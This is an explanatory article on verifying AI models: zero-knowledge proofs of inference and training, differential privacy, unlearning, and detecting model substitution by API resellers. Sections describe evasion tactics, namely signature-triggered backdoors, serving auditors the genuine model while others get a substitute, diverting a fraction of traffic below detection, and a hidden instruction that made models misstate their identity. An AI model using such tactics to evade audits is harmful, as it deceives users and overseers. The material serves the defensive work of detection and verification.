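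A polynomial commitment lets the provider prove the value of a combination of the weights without opening them individually. This step ties the proof to C_M.

The 9 comes from A, which is both the input to the last layer and the output of the layer before it. The user therefore treats the 9 as a claim about that earlier layer's output and runs sumcheck again, repeating this for each layer back to the first. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, which cryptographers call GKR after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. If a layer produces two claims about the same values, a random combination merges them into one. The last claim is about the user's own input, which the user can check directly. A provider that lies about the output must also lie about each earlier layer in turn, until the lie reaches either the committed weights or an input that the user knows.

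The messages in this exchange reveal a little about the weights. The equation above has four unknowns, so a user with four such equations, from different random numbers, could generally solve for the whole matrix. Zero-knowledge systems prevent this by adding random masks to the messages. Sanjaya and colleagues point out that the architecture determines how many values the provider must reveal from each commitment, so the provider knows in advance how much randomness it needs.

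Working backwards through a whole network takes a lot of memory and leaves many processor cores idle. When Sanjaya and colleagues ran zkGPT, an earlier system, on a machine with 192 cores, it stopped getting faster beyond 16 threads. Going from 64 to 256 tokens raised its peak memory from 240.5 GB to 532.4 GB. Their system cuts the network into groups of layers. The provider commits to the values at each boundary, and the proofs on both sides use the same commitment. Because the commitment is binding, the output of one group must be the input of the next, so the provider can prove all the groups at once. On GPT-2, a small language model, this made proving up to 4.83 times faster than with zkGPT. Dividing the input text as well as the layers raised the maximum speedup to 6.84 times. Proving the pieces one after another instead of all at once reduced peak memory by a factor of up to 8.1.

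### Lookup tables for the other functions

Sumcheck works well for additions and multiplications, but functions such as ReLU and the exponential need the lookup tables described earlier. Solberg uses LogUp, which compares two sums of fractions, to check that every input-output pair is in the table.

Take a table of ReLU for the inputs from −2 to 2. A random number, here 10, compresses each pair into one value, the input plus 10 times the output:

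| Input | Output | Compressed value |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −2 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 2 | 22 |

Suppose the network applied ReLU to 1, −2 and 1. Before any random number is known, the provider commits to the pairs it used and to a count for each row of the table. Here the counts are 2 for the row with input 1, 1 for the row with input −2, and 0 for the rest. A second random number, 13, then gives the fractions. The three pairs that the network used give

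1/(13 − 11) + 1/(13 + 2) + 1/(13 − 11) = 16/15

and the table with its counts gives

2/(13 − 11) + 1/(13 + 2) = 16/15

If the provider had claimed that ReLU turns −2 into 2, the compressed value would be 18, and the first sum would be 4/5. No row of the table has the value 18. The provider would need counts that happen to produce the same total at a random number it hasn't seen yet.

The calculation takes place in a finite field, where division is also possible but sums wrap around. In a field with p elements, p copies of the same fraction add up to zero, so a provider could use a false pair exactly p times without changing the sum. Small networks never perform that many lookups, but Sable needs about 700 billion for a text of 16,384 tokens, and its p is only about 2.1 billion. Solberg splits the lookups into groups of at most 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, and checks each group separately.

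In a language model, most lookups for long texts come from attention, the part of the network that compares each token with all earlier ones. Sable looks up an exponential for each of these pairs, so the number of these lookups grows with the square of the text's length. At 16,384 tokens, attention accounts for about half of the total.

*OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) packages such techniques as reusable parts. Each operation in a network has its own zero-knowledge protocol, and an engineer can combine these protocols into proofs for different architectures.

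### Costs from zkLLM to Sable

In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang published zkLLM, which combines sumcheck with lookups and a special protocol for attention. It produces zero-knowledge proofs for models with up to 13 billion weights. According to Solberg, proving one inference takes under fifteen minutes. Gailly and colleagues object that zkLLM covers only certain components of the computation, such as softmax.

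*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved an inference of GPT-2 in under 25 seconds while keeping the weights private. Gailly and colleagues describe it as a partial implementation for a single token. Its proofs also take longer for longer texts. Sanjaya and colleagues measured 147.7 seconds for a proof of 64 tokens, about 1,560 times the 94.55 milliseconds that the model itself took on the same machine.

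DeepProve (2026) covers every token of a reply with zero-knowledge proofs. It proves about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, so proving a 200-token reply takes a little over one minute for GPT-2 and more than two for Gemma 3. Checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Gailly and colleagues reached 1,855 tokens per minute with several machines.

Anthropic's FlashProve works at a much larger scale. Its test model, Llama 4 Maverick, is a mixture of experts with 400.7 billion weights, but each token passes through only about 16 billion of them, and the prover processes only those for that token. Help Net Security reports that the prover loads the weights in layer-sized pieces, so a single 80 GB GPU is enough. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second, or 1,000 in roughly nine seconds. According to Infobae, an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to do the same with that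 model.

These speeds are for tokens that the model reads. By default, a FlashProve proof covers a text of up to 1,024 tokens and shows that one further token is the greedy choice. The provider can also have FlashProve check every token of a stored reply. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that checking every token made no measurable difference to the speed. FlashProve doesn't check sampling or where the reply ends, so a reply that has been cut short still passes as valid.

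Checking every token against the integer model's greedy choice would have rejected all 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference, because each differed in at least one position. FlashProve therefore offers a looser rule that accepts some tokens with lower scores. Under this rule, the proof no longer shows that y = f(M, x), only that the committed model gives each token of y a high enough score. Another model's reply could also meet that condition, so the proof's value depends on how strict the limits are.

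FlashProve hides the weights, although Infobae notes that the time a provider takes to generate a proof might still leak information about them. Sable doesn't hide the weights, but it proves more about the reply, including sampling and the stopping rule. On one GPU, it proves all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds for a text of 4,096 tokens and in 398 seconds for 16,384 tokens. The proof for the shorter text is 134.8 MiB, and a verifier can check it in 19 seconds on one processor core.

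| System | Largest model tested | Hides the weights | What a proof covers | Proving speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | Yes | Parts of one inference, according to Gailly and colleagues | Under 15 min per inference |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | Yes | One token | Under 25 s per inference |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3 | Yes | Every token of a reply | 86 tokens per minute |
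| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion weights | Yes | One greedy token, or every token under a looser rule; no sampling | 110 tokens per second |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | No | A whole reply, with sampling and stopping rule | 44 tokens per second |

The machines and text lengths differ, so the last column gives only a rough idea of progress. Solberg adjusts for model size and text length and finds that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM. By the same measure, FlashProve takes about as long as Sable does on Qwen2.5-32B, even though it also provides zero knowledge. This suggests that hiding the weights need not make proofs much slower.

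### One proof per answer

A provider proves training once per model but needs a new proof of inference for every answer. Many of these inference proofs can share one commitment to the weights. FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to make the commitment, which then serves about 16 million requests before the provider has to make a new one, presumably because each proof uses up some of the randomness that hides the weights. Averaged over those requests, the commitment adds about 0.15 milliseconds to each. The proofs themselves take about nine seconds per request of 1,024 tokens, or nearly five years on one GPU for all 16 million.

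The price per answer is already modest. Solberg puts a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents, although the proof still takes 41 to 50 times as much computing time as the inference itself. Sable assumes that all committed weights lie between −127 and 127. Anyone can check this for open weights, but a provider with secret weights would need one additional range proof per model.

The difference in scale explains why researchers can prove inference for models whose training they can't prove. At Sable's speed, proving the forward passes alone for one trillion tokens of training text would take about 700 years on one GPU, and a proof of training must also cover the gradients and the weight updates.

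Proofs of inference have to be fast because a user expects an answer within seconds, whereas a provider can spend months on a proof of training before it releases the model. FlashProve reaches full speed only when it handles 24 requests together, which takes almost four minutes. For a single request, *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a competing method that shares its name with the Llama model by coincidence, cites a proving time of 58.8 seconds. Its own method avoids this delay because the server only runs the inference, but the client has to store 3.3 GB of data for Llama 4 and do the checking during the conversation.

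A provider can also send the answer at once and the proof later. The lender's customers could wait a few minutes for confirmation of a loan decision, but a program that acts on each answer immediately would act before the proof arrived. Users have to download and check a proof for each answer. Solberg considers Sable's proofs too large to send with every response and plans to shrink them with recursion.

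## What a proof of inference leaves open: where the weights came from

A customer who checks such a proof learns that the lender's committed model produced the score, but nothing about how the lender made that model. The argument has two premises:

1. An accepted proof shows that the provider knows some weights that match the commitment C_M and turn the input x into the output y.
2. A provider can commit to weights of any origin, because the commitment algorithm takes only the weights and a random number.

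A provider that trained its weights as promised and one that got the same weights some other way can prove the same statement with the same witness. The proof therefore gives the verifier no reason to believe one account of the weights' origin over another.

In the worked example, training ended at a weight of 0.92, and the provider returned 2.76 for the input 3. Suppose a second provider never trains anything and types 0.92 into a file. It commits to this number, receives the input 3 and returns 2.76. Its proof passes, because 0.92 × 3 is 2.76. A third provider that stole the number from the first would pass the same check, as would a fourth that started at 0 and reached 0.92 in a single training step on the example (1, 9.2).

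Knowledge soundness doesn't help here, because a thief knows the stolen weights as well as their owner does. Publishing the weights wouldn't help either, since a user would see 0.92 from all four providers. Gong, Liu and Li (2026) make the general point in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that the guarantee is relative to the commitment, so it ties the output to the committed weights and not to any model outside the proof.

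### Claims about origin and claims about behaviour

A claim is about origin if it can be true of one provider and false of another whose model has the same architecture and weights. If it must be true of both or neither, it is about behaviour.

| Claim | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The provider had a licence for its training data | Origin | Two providers can train on the same files, one with a licence and one without |
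| The training procedure was differentially private | Origin | A private procedure and an ordinary one can end at the same weights |
| The provider retrained without a deleted record | Origin | Different datasets can lead to the same weights |
| Training took fewer than 10²⁵ operations | Origin | A provider can reach the same weights by a short run, a long run or copying |
| The model decides at least 95% of cases correctly | Behaviour | The same weights give the same decisions |
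| The model approves men and women at equal rates | Behaviour | The same weights give the same decisions |

Some everyday words cover both kinds of claim. "Fair" can mean that a lender has equal approval rates, or that it never used applicants' sex in training, which is a claim about origin. Even a proof of training would show only that the provider used the committed files, not that it had a licence to use them, which depends on its contracts.

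A model's outputs can be evidence about its origin. If the model reproduces a page from an unpublished book, it probably trained on that book, and a proof of inference shows that the committed model produced the page. But a model that never reproduces the book may still have trained on it.

Some laws depend on how much computation was used to train a model. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) explains that the EU AI Act places requirements on general-purpose models with systemic risk, which include models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The number of operations used is difficult to infer from what a model can do, and AI companies usually keep it secret for competitive reasons. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish announced in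 December 2026 that outsiders had generally overestimated the computing power behind the company's Claude models. He said most of those released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

A verifier can use the public architecture to estimate the computation needed per training token, but not how many tokens the provider trained on. Gong and colleagues also show that a valid proof doesn't establish that the model is effectively as large as its declared architecture.

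### Differential privacy

The lender's finished model can reveal some of the credit histories it learned from. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result. In the definition that Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2025) use in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*, a randomised training procedure T is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P(T(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · P(T(D′) ∈ E) + δ

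for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set E of possible results. When ε and δ are small, a person who sees the finished model can hardly tell whether a particular record was in the data. The definition compares probabilities over many possible runs. A finished model is the result of one run, so it has no ε of its own.

In the fixed-point version of the worked example, training on both examples ends at a weight of 28, while training on the first example alone ends at 6. Without noise, an observer could tell from a final weight of 28 which of these two datasets the provider used. Suppose the provider instead adds a random whole number k to the final weight, with a probability proportional to e^(−|k|/22). The full dataset now leads to 28 if k is 0, and the smaller one leads to 28 if k is 22. A k of 0 is only e, or about 2.7, times as likely as a k of 22. For every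 other final weight, the probabilities under the two datasets also differ by at most a factor of e, so for this pair of datasets ε is 1 and δ is 0. A full guarantee would need such a limit for every pair.

In about one run in 44, k is 0, and the private procedure ends at a weight of 28, as the ordinary one does. Neither a user who receives answers from this weight nor an auditor who sees the weight itself can tell which procedure the provider ran.

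The auditor could try to test the training procedure instead, by submitting datasets to the provider and studying the models that come back. Bell and colleagues prove that such tests can't verify any guarantee of differential privacy. Their proof uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The provider's program checks a fixed place in the dataset and trains privately unless that place contains a valid signature. The auditor doesn't have the key, so it has practically no chance of triggering the non-private training.

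A server can have a similar back door that sends the training data to anyone whose input contains a valid signature. Requiring a proof of inference for every answer wouldn't close it, because the person with the key doesn't need a proof.

The verifier therefore needs evidence about the training itself. The usual private training procedure, DP-SGD, adds noise to the gradients. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) points out that researchers have studied how to design and audit such procedures much more than how to verify that a provider ran one.

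Bell and colleagues propose a procedure for convex losses that is easier to verify. In each of its phases, the provider finds a point close to the minimum of a loss and adds random noise to it. The provider proves that the point is close enough and that the noise is properly random, but not how it found the point. The proof must cover the noise because no one can tell from the final weights whether the noise was random or chosen by the provider. Verification took three hours on a laptop for logistic regression on a problem the size of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. An earlier method that checks DP-SGD took about 100 hours.

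### Deleted records

Suppose the person behind the example (1, 2) asks the lender to delete it. Data protection laws such as the EU's GDPR give people this right. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove a record's influence from a trained model. The lender could retrain without the record, which takes a lot of computation, or adjust the existing weights to approximate what retraining would have produced.

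Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that the weights alone can't show whether a model was trained on a particular record or has unlearned it. They compare training to building a Lego castle from borrowed blocks. If two friends each lend an identical block and only one is used, the builder can return the unused block to whichever friend asks and leave the castle as it is. Similarly, if two customers have identical records, a model trained on one could equally have come from the other.

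Even different records can produce the same weights. In the worked example, the gradient at a weight of 0 is −xy, which is −2 for both (1, 2) and (2, 1). Training on (2, 1) and then (2, 4) therefore gives the same weights as before, 0.2 and 0.92. After the deletion request, the lender could keep its model, replace (1, 2) with (2, 1) in its training log and claim that it had never used the deleted record. Every step in the log would still be correct. Thudi and colleagues call this forging and conclude that a provider can make an auditable claim only about the procedure it ran. They suggest using verifiable computation to support such claims.

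Later work suggests that forging is difficult for larger models. The records with a gradient of −2 in the example lie on the curve xy = 2, which has no area, so a record drawn at random almost never falls on it. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) prove a general version of this in *The Measure of Deception*. If the forged gradient may differ from the original by at most τ, the volume of suitable records shrinks at least as fast as τ^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of dimensions of the data and r is, roughly, the number of directions in which changing a record hardly affects the gradient. For d = 100 and r = 2, dividing τ by ten divides this bound by 10⁴⁹. A forger can search for a suitable record, but Dixit and colleagues argue that such records would look unusual enough for a statistical test to detect.

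Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, tested the existing attacks on several kinds of neural network. A forger could try to pass off its errors as the floating-point rounding that also affects honest recomputation, but the errors from forged batches were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier who repeated the steps would notice. If the data can be any real numbers, there may be unlimited exact substitutes for a batch. But a forged image must have valid pixel values, and Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding exact substitutes that meet this requirement may be computationally infeasible even for logistic regression.

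These results protect a verifier who can examine the training log. A user with only a proof of inference has no log, so the lender doesn't need to forge one. It can commit to its old weights again with a new random number ρ, and because the commitment is hiding, nobody can tell from the two commitments that they contain the same model. The lender can then give customers valid proofs for a model it falsely claims to have retrained. Customers might notice that the model gives exactly the same answers as before, but the lender would prevent that by changing the weights slightly.

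*zkUnlearner* (2025) therefore proves the unlearning process itself in zero knowledge and adds defences against two known ways of forging batches.

An auditor can also test an unlearning method statistically, as Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) do in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*. They run training and unlearning many times. Each run adds a random half of the candidate batches to the training data, then applies the unlearning method to remove their influence. The auditor guesses from the finished model which batches were added and then unlearned. If the guesses are reliably better than chance, they give a lower bound on an ε similar to the one in differential privacy.

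For several methods without formal guarantees, this bound often exceeded 50 to 60, which means almost no protection. Methods with proven guarantees had very small bounds. A small bound may only mean that the auditor guessed badly, so it doesn't confirm a guarantee. The test also needs many runs of the provider's procedure, but a committed model comes from only one.

### Testing the model and ignoring its history

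An auditor can test a committed model for accuracy and fairness without knowing how the lender made it, provided that the auditor draws fresh test cases after the lender has committed to the model. An applicant who wants a correct and fair decision might therefore not need to know where the weights came from. Luck and colleagues define an audit as secure if any model that passes must have the property in question, regardless of how the provider produced it, even if the provider set the weights directly.

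For such claims, testing is better evidence than a proof of training. A poor model can have a valid proof of training, as the model with a weight of 0.92 does, but a test would show that it is poor.

Proving a model's quality can also take far less computation than proving its training. In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) prove a measure of quality for VGG-11 in 88.87 minutes. They estimate that proving 150 passes of training step by step would take 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years. To compute the measure, they repeatedly push the weights a little in directions that increase the loss and record how much it rises. They use this instead of test accuracy because a model can score well while it is overfitted or contains a back door that reacts only to a particular trigger. In their experiments, models whose loss rose less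 tended to do better on new data. However, the measure uses the training data, so the certificate still depends on where those data came from. Tan and colleagues assume that someone has authenticated them so that the provider can't make them up.

Testing a model is not enough when people have an interest in how it was trained. A customer who asked for their data to be deleted has a right to that even if the model decides every case correctly. An author whose book the provider copied without permission has a complaint however well the model writes. A regulator applying the 10²⁵ threshold needs to know how much computation the provider used, which a test score doesn't measure. Luck and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for differential privacy. Their method of certifying accuracy doesn't extend to it, because existing certificates of private training are essentially proofs of training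 on data that the provider chose.

A proof of inference also cannot establish some claims about a model's behaviour. "No input makes the model reveal its training data" is a claim about behaviour, because whether it is true depends only on the weights. But a test covers a limited number of inputs, and it would miss a back door that opens only for a valid signature.

### zkLLMPoT: an evaluation under the name of training

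zkLLMPoT applies the idea of testing a committed model to language models. The provider commits to its weights before the auditor picks the test text. Liang and colleagues also have the auditor fix beforehand what to measure and which values are acceptable, and the provider has to turn the architecture and the measurement into a circuit before it sees the text. The auditor accepts if the proof passes and the measured value is in the acceptable range.

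The standard measurement is the loss that developers use in training. It is the sum of −log p over the tokens to be predicted, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the loss is about 4.16. Dividing this by 3 and taking the exponential gives 4, so the model's average uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among four equally likely tokens.

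The provider runs the model forward once and proves that run. Gradients and weight updates don't appear in the relation, so the proof takes no longer for a model trained for a million steps than for one trained for ten. The proving times of 41 to 131 seconds are for test sequences of 512 tokens. The team didn't time a complete proof. They timed each main type of operation separately, on artificial data with the dimensions of real models, and added up the times according to how often each operation occurs. For the smaller models, softmax takes more than half of the proving time, and committing to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds, but only once per model.

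Suppose a provider advertises a model as adapted to medical text. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which such adaptation reduced the loss on unseen biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. A proof that the model's loss is near 0.99 on text the auditor picked would support the claim that it predicts medical language well. It wouldn't show whether the provider trained the model on licensed journals, pirated copies or hospital records, or whether the provider trained it at all rather than copying someone else's.

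The provider can also prove that its model improves on a second committed model, but this does not prove that training produced the improvement. In the worked example, the auditor picks the test case (3, 6). The loss (half the squared error) is 18 at a weight of 0 and about 5.25 at a weight of 0.92. A provider that typed in both weights can prove this improvement as easily as one that trained from the first to the second.

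The auditor can choose other measurements and reuse the same circuit for the model. The difference in loss between two groups of test cases measures one kind of fairness, and the loss on prompts that the model should refuse can serve as a safety check. An unusually low loss on a single sequence suggests that the model has memorised it. Of these measurements, this comes closest to supporting a claim about the weights' origin, but a high loss doesn't show that the sequence was absent from the training data. Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety or provenance.

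### Open weights

If the provider publishes its weights, anyone can recompute a commitment such as Sable's from the file and compare it with the one in a proof. For a hiding commitment, the provider must also publish the random number ρ. The comparison shows whether the published model produced the answer.

Publishing the model also makes claims about its behaviour easier to check, because anyone can run it on their own test cases without the provider's help. Luck and colleagues note that an audit of an open model needs neither zero knowledge nor a commitment to the weights.

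Publishing a model's weights doesn't settle claims about where they came from. Bell and colleagues' result on differential privacy and Thudi and colleagues' argument about deleted records both apply to published models too. Researchers with the weights can search for memorised text more thoroughly than users who see only a few answers, and they can compare the weights with those of other published models for signs of copying. These searches may expose a false claim, but a search that finds nothing doesn't confirm the developer's account. For example, anyone can check that a Sable proof refers to the published weights of Qwen2.5-32B, but those weights don't include a list of the training texts or a count of the operations used in training.

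## What a proof of training leaves open: which model answers the user

Suppose the auditor accepts the lender's proof that the stated training procedure turned the data behind C_D into the weight 0.92 behind C_w. The model with this weight is the proven model, and the model that computes customers' answers is the served model. The proof doesn't show that they are the same.

In the worked example, the lender can load a weight of 0.5 onto its server instead of the proven 0.92. A customer who sends 3 then receives 1.5, although the proven model would have returned 2.76. The proof remains valid, and the auditor would still accept it. The lender completed it before any customer sent an input, and the proof's statement contains no input, output or server. The lender could even delete every copy of the proven weight, because knowledge soundness guarantees only that the lender knew the weight when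 it produced the proof.

Binding doesn't prevent this either. It stops the lender from opening C_w to 0.5, but the lender never opens C_w when it answers a customer. As Balan and colleagues put it, a proof of training confirms only that such a model exists. The proof helps users only if something else convinces them that their answers come from that model.

Model substitution means serving a model other than the one named, certified or paid for. The obvious motive is to save money, but Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a busy provider might also send requests to a different version without meaning to deceive anyone. The lender, however, might deceive a regulator by proving that it trained a model without data on applicants' sex, then serving a more profitable model that uses that data.

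### Why a published hash doesn't help

The lender could publish a hash of its weights with no random number mixed in. In the one-weight example, this would expose the substitution, because the customer could divide 1.5 by 3, hash 0.5 and see that the result doesn't match the published hash.

A customer of a language model can't work out the weights from a reply, so they can't compute the hash of those weights. The server can also attach the correct hash to every reply, whichever model produced it.

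An auditor with access to the weights can hash the file the lender hands over, but the server may load a different file the next day. Sending test questions to the server doesn't prove which model answers other users either. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025) recall the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which the cars' software behaved differently in tests than on the road. Similarly, a provider that recognises the auditor's account or style of questioning can answer the auditor with the proven model and everyone else with another.

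### Unlearning without redeployment

Verifiable unlearning is the clearest example of this gap, because the person who asks for deletion cares about the model in use. A provider can't show from the weights alone that it has removed a record, so *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) has it prove the procedure instead. After each round of additions or deletions, the provider publishes new commitments to the model and the dataset, and proves that the agreed procedure led from the old pair to the new one. Anyone who asked for a deletion also receives a proof of non-membership, which shows that their record is not in the new dataset.

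Users, or an auditor they trust, must also check every later update, because the provider could otherwise put the record back. The paper's definition of security is about exactly this threat. An attacker who controls the server wins by proving that it deleted a record and then getting the same record into the training data of a later round that users accept. In a secure scheme, no attacker with limited computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. (If the provider adds the same data under a new identifier, the scheme counts it as a different record.)

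Eisenhofer and colleagues implemented three methods of unlearning. The weights below come from applying each method to the earlier request to delete the example (1, 2), with an unlearning rate of 0.1 for the last method. The proving times are from their own test, in which they deleted ten of 100 records from a linear regression model.

| Method | What the provider does | New weight | Proving time in their test |
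|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Starts again from 0 and trains only on (2, 4) | 0.8 | 4 min 58 s |
| Amnesiac unlearning | Subtracts the 0.2 that the step on (1, 2) added | 0.72 | 2 min 18 s |
| Optimisation-based unlearning | Takes a step that increases the loss on (1, 2) | 0.812 | 53 s |

The last two methods are approximate. Amnesiac unlearning, for example, doesn't undo the first step's effect on the size of the second.

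Whichever method the lender uses, it can prove that it followed the method correctly and still keep the old weight, 0.92, on the server. A customer who sends 3 after the deletion receives 2.76, as before. The person whose data point was (1, 2) has a valid proof, but it is about the training data of a model that the lender doesn't use to answer customers.

Eisenhofer and colleagues acknowledge that the provider must also use the newest model for inference, but they treat proving this as a separate problem. Balan and colleagues list as a gap in the scheme that it has no mechanism to show redeployment. According to Eisenhofer and colleagues, a provider might cheat to avoid the computation that unlearning takes or the loss of quality that may follow. The gap matters because a provider that has done the computation and produced the proofs can still avoid the loss of quality by never deploying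 the new model.

### Substitution in commercial services

The published evidence on substitution concerns companies that host or resell other developers' models. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined 31 endpoints from nine companies, with each endpoint offering one of four Llama models. Meta publishes the weights of these models, so it was possible to run them and compare the answers. In the summer of 2024, 11 of the 31 endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights by more than chance would explain.

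Their test measures how often answers agree. Suppose a prompt asks for a colour. The reference model says red 80% of the time and blue 20%, while the served model says each half the time. Two answers from the reference model agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two answers from the served model agree with probability 0.5, and so do one answer from each. The distance between the models is

0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18

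and it would be 0 if they were identical. For longer answers, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two texts have the same token or character. They compare many pairs of samples from the reference model with each other to learn how large a distance chance alone can produce.

With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model in a median of 77.4% of trials, at a false alarm rate of 5%. It always detected a swap for a different model, except between some Llama models, where it succeeded about three times in four. Auditing an endpoint on one set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

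A mistake in the sampling settings could also make a test fail, so a failed test doesn't prove that a company swapped the model. Some differences were large, though. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found stronger signs of substitution in shadow APIs. These services resell access to models such as GPT-5 in places the official services don't cover, and they don't document where the answers come from. The team found 17 of them in the code behind 187 research papers and tested three, with eight models each. They used LLMmap, a program that sends a set of questions and compares the answers with those of known models. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, LLMmap matched the answers to a model other than the one advertised. Two services sold access to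 GPT-5, but the answers looked like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

To check this result, Zhang and colleagues set up six endpoints of their own, three honest and three with a substitute model. LLMmap wrongly flagged an honest endpoint in 3% of trials and missed a substitute in 5%. At a 3% false alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so 11 are unlikely to be due to chance. The test by Gao and colleagues missed 18.67% of the substitutions.

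The largest loss of quality occurred at three resellers' endpoints that LLMmap identified as Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model they advertised. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's own service answered 83.82% correctly, while each reseller's endpoint answered about 37% correctly. A customer who relied on LLMmap alone would have accepted these endpoints. Zhang and colleagues don't establish what caused the loss.

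### How a provider can avoid detection

A provider can replace the model for only some requests. If the substitute in the colour example handles 20% of requests, users see red 74% of the time instead of 80%. The distance is then 0.0072, a twenty-fifth of the 0.18 under full replacement, because it scales with the square of the substitute's share of requests.

Cai and colleagues tried this with two Llama models of 70 billion weights, mixing in answers from compressed copies. When 20% of the answers came from a compressed copy, the test flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one. On smaller models, it detected fewer than 20% of the compressed copies even when they produced all the answers, a much weaker result than Gao and colleagues had reported. Cai and colleagues also trained text classifiers on 10,000 answers per version to tell compressed models from the originals.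 The classifiers were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, no better than chance, although similar classifiers can tell unrelated models apart about 98% of the time.

Asking a model for its name is even less reliable. When Cai and colleagues put a hidden instruction before the question, telling other companies' models that they were Llama, most of them gave Llama as their name.

*KBF* (2026) identifies models by questions at the edge of their knowledge and measures how much traffic a provider can divert before an auditor notices. When Kimi K2 replaced Claude Opus, the auditor detected the substitution 95% of the time once Kimi K2 handled 34% of requests, or 23% with a second round of questions. When GLM-5 replaced Claude Sonnet, the same detection rate required GLM-5 to handle 75% of requests, or 55% with a second round. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) shows that an auditor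 can estimate the combined share of two substitutes that give similar answers, but not the share of each.

A newer test detects a complete swap very cheaply. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use the fact that language models favour different answers when asked to choose at random. Asked for a random number, one model may favour 7 and another 42. The auditor asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers to each question from the genuine model. The team tested 16 models, which gives 240 pairs of claimed model and substitute. For the four models whose costs they analysed, the verdict was correct more than 99.5% of the time, and an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

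Miao and colleagues point out that a dishonest service could recognise the questions and pass them on to the genuine model. An honest service could also trigger an alarm, because for some models even a small change in the settings alters the answers enough.

All of these tests need reference answers known to come from the right model. Gao and colleagues had Meta's weights, and Miao and colleagues mostly used the developers' official services. The lender's customers have no such reference, because only the lender runs the proven model. If the lender supplied the reference answers, it could compute them with the weight of 0.5, and they would perfectly match the answers it gives customers.

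The tests also assess a service as a whole, while the customer wants to know about one decision. A lender that used a different model for one application in a thousand would pass all the tests.

### Attested hardware

Some chips can run a program in a trusted execution environment, which is isolated from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. The chip hashes the software and data loaded into this environment and signs the hash with a key from the manufacturer. Customers can check the signature and compare the hash with a published one to confirm which program and weights are running, without needing the weights themselves. With a hiding commitment, the program could recompute C_w from the weight and its random number inside the environment and report whether it matches.

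This protection slows a model only slightly. Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3 8B on an Nvidia H100 with and without it. The protected version produced 2.88% fewer tokens per second with 64 requests at once, and about 15% fewer with a single request. FlashProve's proofs take far more computation.

The customer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. Somebody must also have reviewed the software, since the hash of a secret program doesn't show what it does. The program could load the right weights and then forward every question to another server. Cai and colleagues therefore call for open-source software, and they see getting providers to adopt such hardware as the main obstacle. Balan and colleagues warn that attackers can compromise these chips, and the provider is well placed to try because the chip is in its own data centre.

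### Repeating the computation

Someone who has the weights can check an answer by running the model again. Comparing the texts exactly doesn't work, because of floating-point rounding. When Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services and always took the most likely token, the outputs never fully matched the ones from their own copy. Comparing token probabilities works better, but many services return few or none.

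TOPLOC avoids this problem by recording values from inside the model. According to *VeriLLM* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025), the provider saves the 128 largest values from the final layer after every 32 tokens and compresses them to 258 bytes. A checker runs the model on the finished text and compares the values, allowing for small rounding differences. Wang and colleagues estimate that checking takes about 1% of the time needed to generate the text.

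TOPLOC needs a trusted party to repeat the computation. VeriLLM replaces this party with a network of computers that check each other's work. A random draw determines which computers check an answer and which values they compare. The scheme is secure if at least one checker is honest.

In both systems, the checkers hold the weights, which the lender wants to keep secret. The lender could give the weights to an auditor, who would repeat the calculation for customers. But the customers would have to trust the auditor and let a second organisation see their loan applications.

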